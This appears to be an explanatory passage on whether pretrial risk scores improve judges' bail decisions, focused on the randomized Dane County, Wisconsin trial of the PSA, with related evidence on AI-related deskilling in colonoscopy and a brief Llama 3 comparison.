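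How long people worked alone before asking for help seems to have mattered more than how often they asked. Wu and colleagues found that people who spent a larger share of their time working independently improved more, and that the number of requests no longer predicted improvement once they accounted for this. Good learners may just need less help, but the result gives some support to asking judges for their own forecast before showing them the score, even in a court that always shows it.

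These experiments all tested people soon after the help ended. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

Evidence on experienced professionals comes mostly from medicine and is mixed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with an AI that detects polyps, growths that can become cancerous.

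| Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while the AI was on. After accounting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear sign that either group was better or worse afterwards than before. But the study had no comparison group that never used the AI. Less experienced doctors might have improved with practice anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

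An earlier Polish study did find a decline. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Budzyń and colleagues looked at examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The share that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4 percent in the three months after. By then the clinics were using AI in other examinations, so this may be the nearest medical parallel to a judge who sees a score in only some cases. The result suggests that intermittent advice doesn't automatically protect skill. But the study wasn't randomized, and the patients or other conditions may have changed.

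This evidence is little help in predicting what judges would learn if they also found out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI, only six of which told participants the outcomes. It also notes that feedback is less useful when it is noisy or delayed. Pretrial outcomes are both noisy and delayed, and Green and Chen's workers did worse when they got feedback after every forecast. Feedback on many cases at once might work better. For example, a judge could be told that 15 of the last 50 people she rated at 10 percent risk committed misconduct.

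A court system could test whether scores build or erode judges' skill by using the design that Wang and Baiocchi propose. Some judges would always see scores, some would never see them, and others would start or stop seeing them at randomly chosen times. Comparing judges who had just lost the scores with judges who had never had them would measure the skilling effect directly. Comparing selective with constant advice would also require a group of judges who saw scores only in selected cases before losing them.

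## A randomized trial in a Wisconsin court: which cases should come with a score

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, has already done part of what such a test requires. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, it gave the judge the PSA in only a random half of first appearances. Ben-Michael and colleagues used some of the data to measure whether the score reduced the judge's errors and to estimate which cases should come with one.

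### The hearings

Dane County calls the judges at these hearings commissioners. One of them, Jason Hanson, heard the great majority of the cases in the trial, according to an interim report by Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. The DMF is the county's formula for turning scores into a recommendation. The court handled about 20 to 40 people in an afternoon, spending three to seven minutes on each.

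These hearings were short, but the judge could learn a good deal that was not in the PSA. Defendants appeared in person, alongside a prosecutor and a public defender. Each morning, someone from the public defender's office tried to interview new arrivals at the jail about their home, family and job. The judge could question the lawyers and look up court records on a computer.

Wisconsin law allows detention without bail, but the procedure is so burdensome that Greiner and colleagues found no case in which anyone had tried it. A judge who didn't want to release someone on a signature bond, which requires no money up front, therefore had to set cash bail, knowing the person might be unable to pay.

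In even-numbered cases, staff printed the PSA and its recommendation and gave copies to the judge and both lawyers. In odd-numbered cases, nobody got a copy. The judge often asked the lawyers to explain why they disagreed with the printout, so the trial measures the effect of giving the score to the lawyers as well as the judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the interim data, which cover about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. They describe the results as an illustration of their method, not the trial's final analysis.

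### Measuring a change in errors that nobody can count

In this study, a decision is an error if it doesn't fit what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. The records show false negatives, such as a new arrest after a signature bond, but not false positives, where a defendant got cash bail but would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond.

Random assignment gets around this selective labels problem. The two halves of the trial should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of those people gets either a signature bond, which is a correct release, or cash bail, which is a false positive. So if showing the score leads to 20 more correct releases, it must also lead to 20 fewer false positives.

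Here is an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each half:

| | No score | Score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct release) | 600 | 620 | +20 |
| Signature bond, new crime (false negative) | 180 | 190 | +10 |
| Cash bail, would have stayed out of trouble (false positive) | unknown | unknown | −20 |

The score adds 10 false negatives and removes 20 false positives, so errors fall by 10 per 1,000 cases.

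The total number of errors remains unknown because it depends on how many defendants would stay out of trouble. If 700 of every 1,000 would, false positives fall from 100 to 80 and total errors from 280 to 270. If 750 would, false positives fall from 150 to 130 and total errors from 330 to 320. Total errors fall by 10 in both cases.

In general, with ℓ for how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative:

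Change in errors = change in false negatives − ℓ × change in correct releases

(Some copies of the paper are missing the minus sign in the step that leads to this formula. Without it, every extra correct release would count as an extra false positive.) When both errors are equally bad, ℓ is 1 and the example gives 10 − 20 = −10. If a false positive is half as bad as a false negative, the example gives 10 − 10 = 0, and the score makes no difference overall.

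The argument holds even if the judge's reasons aren't on record, which makes it more secure than most comparisons based on court records. But it assumes that the score affects what defendants do only by influencing the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. That wasn't strictly true in Dane County, for two reasons.

Defendants usually heard about the score. Hanson normally mentioned the PSA when he announced a decision, and if he forgot, a staff member often did. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing where the official called the case close and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Hearing about the score probably didn't change many people's behavior.

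Supervision is a more serious concern. When the judge referred someone for supervision without choosing a level, pretrial staff used the level on the printout if there was one and their own judgement if there wasn't. Suppose the printed levels prevented five new crimes per 1,000 defendants. Even if every bail decision stayed the same, there would be five fewer false negatives and five more correct releases, so the formula would give a drop of 10 errors. In practice the distortion was probably small, since the final results show no drop in new crimes when the score was available.

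### What the score changed

The judge did respond to the PSA. These percentages come from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report:

| | No score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |
| Decisions that differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |

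Staff could calculate the PSA's recommendation for every case, even when the judge didn't see it. The score brought the judge's decisions closer to the recommendations without making him noticeably stricter or more lenient overall. Greiner and colleagues also found that bail types and amounts varied less when the judge had the score, which suggests that it made his decisions more consistent.

But Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not significantly change how often he was wrong, whether they counted all errors, false negatives or false positives. This held overall and separately for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants.

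The trial could easily have missed a small benefit. Agreement with the recommendations rose by about 5.6 percentage points. If that means the judge changed his mind in 5.6 percent of cases, and 60 percent of those changes were right, errors would fall by only a net 1.1 points. A rough calculation from the sample size puts the margin of error at about 7 points either way, before any statistical adjustment. The results rule out a large benefit, because the score changed too few decisions to produce one.

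The final results cover the whole trial and follow each defendant for two years. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a January 2024 summary by Danser, Greiner and colleagues, reports that the score shifted the judge's decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest, 45 percent got a signature bond when the judge had the score, compared with 58 percent when he did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

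Those shifts had no detectable effect on outcomes. New criminal activity followed in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent without. The score also made no significant difference to missed court dates, new violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Findings from other courts are similar. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' real decisions.

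Hanson would not have expected this. Before he knew the results, he told the researchers that the PSA was the best tool he had and improved his decisions. When they asked what he would say if it had no effect on outcomes, he replied, "I'd be astonished." So a judge's own impression is a poor way to find out whether a score helps.

Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations, though neither is certain. The PSA may not have separated risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. The bail decision may also have made little difference to how defendants behaved. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, for example, low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way whatever the judge decided.

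If that estimate is right, it also affects what a "correct" decision means. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the defendant would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if he pays the bail and commits the crime anyway. A judge could therefore make fewer errors by this measure without preventing any crime. Fewer false positives would still be a benefit, since fewer people would have to find bail money or stay in jail needlessly. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they would need stronger assumptions to consider how a defendant would behave under both decisions.

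### The PSA and a language model on their own

The judge made the decision at every hearing in the trial, so the PSA's error rate can't be compared with the judge's in the same way. But the records do put limits on the difference between the two rates.

In 195 of the 943 hearings without a score, the judge gave a signature bond where the PSA would have recommended cash bail, and those people's outcomes are known. In another 89, the judge set cash bail where the PSA would have recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what those people would have done if they had been given one. The judge and the PSA agreed in the remaining hearings, so those cases don't affect the comparison.

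Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of the 195 committed a new crime. The PSA was then right in about 58 cases and the judge in the other 137, so following the PSA would have added 137 false positives. In the other group, following it could have removed at most 89, if none of those people would have committed a new crime. The PSA would therefore have produced at least 48 more false positives than the judge.

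The effect on total errors is much less certain. The PSA makes 79 more errors than the judge among the 195. It could make anywhere from 89 fewer to 89 more among the 89, so the total difference lies between 10 fewer errors and 168 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow ranges like this by combining information from both halves of the trial.

The PSA alone produced significantly more false positives than the judge did, and there was generally no significant difference in false negatives. For new crimes of any kind, the PSA's total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's among non-white defendants, but not among defendants overall. For violent crimes, it was significantly higher among defendants overall. The paper's summary that the PSA was less accurate than the judge is therefore best supported for false positives.

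Whether the judge or the PSA is better also depends on how bad each error is. For new crimes of any kind, the judge was clearly better if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. At lower ratios, the results are inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no ratio from 0.01 to 100 at which the PSA was clearly better.

The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, by giving it the facts that the PSA uses and asking it to choose between release and cash bail. It produced more false positives than the judge in every group of defendants, and its false negatives were generally not significantly different. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because Llama 3 is old by now and had none of the information that came out at the hearing. The researchers also instructed it to set cash bail if the risks were "too high" without defining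 a threshold, so it had to choose how strict to be.

### Why algorithms beat judges in other studies

In New York and the mid-Atlantic city, algorithms did better than most judges. The Wisconsin results are compatible with this because the studies make different comparisons. The court-record studies compare a judge with an algorithm that releases the same number of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the judge with the PSA's actual recommendations, which were much stricter than the judge's decisions. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the judge set it in about 25 percent.

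An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge and still make more errors if its cutoff is too strict. In this invented example, 250 of 1,000 defendants would commit a new crime on a signature bond:

| | Cash bail | False positives | False negatives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Algorithm with its own cutoff | 360 | 230 | 120 | 350 |
| Same algorithm at the judge's rate | 250 | 150 | 150 | 300 |

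The last two rows use the same scores and differ only in the cutoff, which determines whether the algorithm does worse or better than the judge.

The effect of the cutoff is clearest for violent crime. Only about 5 percent of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. If a tool recommends cash bail for 36 percent, roughly 30 of every 100 defendants will be false positives even if the tool identifies every violent one. The judge set cash bail less often and so had fewer chances to make this mistake. That probably explains why the PSA looked worst on violent crime.

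The difference in strictness means that the two sets of results can both be right, but it doesn't prove that the PSA would have outperformed this judge at the same rate of cash bail. If the PSA did a poor job of separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, it might have done worse anyway. Hanson also had more information than the mid-Atlantic judges, and because he heard most of the cases, the results may reflect one unusually good judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues have made their data public, and their method works for any rule that can be calculated from the recorded facts. A researcher could therefore raise the PSA's cutoff until it recommended cash bail for 25 percent of defendants, then compare it with the judge again.

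Both comparisons are useful to a court considering the PSA. The comparison at equal rates shows whether the scores contain information the judge is missing. The Wisconsin comparison shows what would happen if the court adopted the PSA's current recommendations unchanged. If the second result is bad, the court might need to change the cutoff rather than hide the scores.

### The estimated policy

An average effect near zero can hide cases in which the score helps and others in which it does harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a rule that would show the score only where it helps. Write π(*x*) = 1 if the policy shows the score in cases with recorded facts *x*, and π(*x*) = 0 if it doesn't. The policy's error rate is then:

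Error rate with no scores + average of π(*x*) × [change in false negatives − ℓ × change in correct releases]

The expression in brackets is the earlier formula applied separately to each kind of case, and reversing its sign gives the value of advice. A randomized trial therefore lets researchers estimate the value of advice in a real court, despite the missing outcomes.

Another invented example shows which cases the policy is meant to identify. The changes are per 100 cases of each kind, and both errors count as equally bad.

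| Kind of case | Share of hearings | Change in false negatives | Change in correct releases | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 16% | −8 | −2 | −6 |
| All others | 84% | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Showing judges the score in every case would reduce errors by only about 0.1 per 100 hearings, which is too small a change for any trial to detect. Showing it only for people with high scores would reduce errors by about 1 per 100 hearings.

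The researchers considered only simple policies based on the PSA's three scores. If a policy showed the score for one defendant, it also had to show it for anyone whose scores were at least as high on all three measures. They also allowed the reverse, where the policy had to show it for anyone whose scores were at least as low. Requiring a consistent direction makes the policy easy to explain and reduces the risk of fitting it to chance patterns in a small sample.

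The best policy they found shows the judge the PSA only if the violence flag is set and the scores for failure to appear and new arrest are both fairly high. About 300 of the 1,891 defendants had the flag, so the judge would see the PSA in at most 16 percent of cases.

Compared with never showing the score, the policy lowers the error rate by one error per 100 hearings, or roughly 22 errors a year based on the about 2,200 eligible hearings in the trial's first year. Ben-Michael and colleagues emphasize that the gain is small. It is also uncertain, since a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about two errors per 100 hearings in either direction. Picking the best of many policies and measuring its gain on the same data also tends to exaggerate the gain.

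The map is consistent with the finding from New York that judges release too many of the riskiest defendants. But Rambachan also found mistakes at very low predicted risk, and the restriction on the policies excludes any that show the score at both extremes and hide it in between. We therefore can't tell from this result whether such a policy would do better.

Hanson told the researchers that he paid little attention to the violence flag because he doubted that it separated defendants well. If the policy works, it may be because the flag picks out people with long records, for whom the rest of the printout is useful, and not because he learned anything from the flag itself.

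A policy like this would also make the advice stricter overall. Defendants with high scores mostly get recommendations for cash bail, so the judge would still see those recommendations but lose most of the ones for signature bonds. In the trial, he set cash bail against a recommendation for a signature bond in 9.4 percent of all cases without the score and 7.4 percent with it. That difference could be due to chance. But if it is real, switching from always showing the score to this policy would mean about two more people per 100 getting cash bail against the PSA's recommendation. Some of them would presumably have committed crimes, but others would have been false positives.

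### When to follow the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated a rule for when the court should adopt the PSA's recommendation instead of just showing it to the judge.

This rule is harder to estimate because it depends partly on what people given cash bail would have done if given a signature bond instead. The researchers therefore assumed the worst about the PSA wherever the data were inconclusive. Their rule follows the PSA only if doing so reduces errors even under that assumption.

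The resulting map is similar. The court should follow the PSA only if the violence flag is set and the other two scores are relatively high. The gain is 0.004 in the worst case, or four fewer errors per 1,000 hearings.

When the PSA recommends cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the outcome is known and the comparison is straightforward. When the PSA recommends a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, the outcome under a signature bond is unknown, so the rule uses the worst case, in which every one of those defendants would have committed a crime. On that assumption, following a recommendation to release almost never looks better than leaving the decision to the judge. The map's advice not to follow the PSA for people with low scores therefore mostly reflects missing outcomes and isn't evidence that the PSA is wrong about them.

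The policy for showing the score doesn't have this problem, because the trial also directly measured how showing the score changed errors among people with low scores. The estimates suggest that it didn't help in those cases.

### When one case affects the next

All these estimates assume that showing the score in one hearing doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible, since a judge might otherwise remember a score from a defendant's earlier hearing. They also cite earlier work on the trial that found evidence consistent with the assumption.

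But using first arrests doesn't stop a judge from learning how the PSA works in general. Hanson told Greiner and colleagues that he got better at guessing what the tool would have shown in cases without a printout as he got used to it. He knew he couldn't be sure, because the staff who calculated the scores had searched more records than he could. Still, his decisions without the score may have differed from those of a judge who had never used one.

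This would make the score look less useful than it is. Suppose the score removes three errors per 100 cases, compared with a judge who has never seen the PSA. If what the judge learns from it also removes two errors per 100 in the cases without a printout, the trial will show a benefit of only one error per 100. Bad habits learned from the score could carry over in the same way and hide some of its harm.

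The problem is worse for the estimated policy. In the trial, the judge saw the score in half of all cases, chosen at random. Under the policy, he would see it in 16 percent at most, and possibly in closer to 5 percent, since the flag alone isn't enough. The results at 50 percent may not hold at 5 percent, for several reasons:

- The judge might respond differently to advice that he rarely sees. He might follow it more, if there is a scarcity effect, or he might forget how to interpret it.
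- He would learn less about how the PSA treats ordinary defendants, because he would see only printouts with high scores.
- A missing printout would mean something. In the trial, it meant only that the case number was odd. Under the policy, it would mean that the defendant didn't have the flag together with high scores, and a judge who knew the rule could take that as a reason to release.

A small drop in the judge's accuracy could cancel the expected gain. Showing him the score in 16 percent of cases is expected to remove one error per 100 hearings, assuming nothing changes in the other 84 percent. The gain would disappear if less practice with the PSA led him to make 1.2 more errors per 100 of those other cases, and it would double if the missing printouts made him more accurate by the same amount. The trial can't show whether either would happen, because the judge saw the score equally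 often throughout.

Dane County soon increased that frequency instead. From January 3, 2020, it printed the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The council that oversees the county's justice reforms didn't hear the trial's final results until four years later. The change from half of cases to all of them could in principle show whether frequency matters, but the pandemic disrupted courts and jails about two months after the change, so a simple comparison of the two periods would be unreliable. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as something that commissioners may use but don't have to follow.

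The most direct check would be to include a group of judges who follow this policy in the kind of trial Wang and Baiocchi propose. Assigning judges instead of cases would let the judges' habits adjust to how often they saw the score. But a rough calculation that ignores differences between judges suggests that a study would need about 100,000 hearings to detect a difference of one error per 100. Dane County would take more than 40 years to hold that many hearings, so many courts would have to take part.
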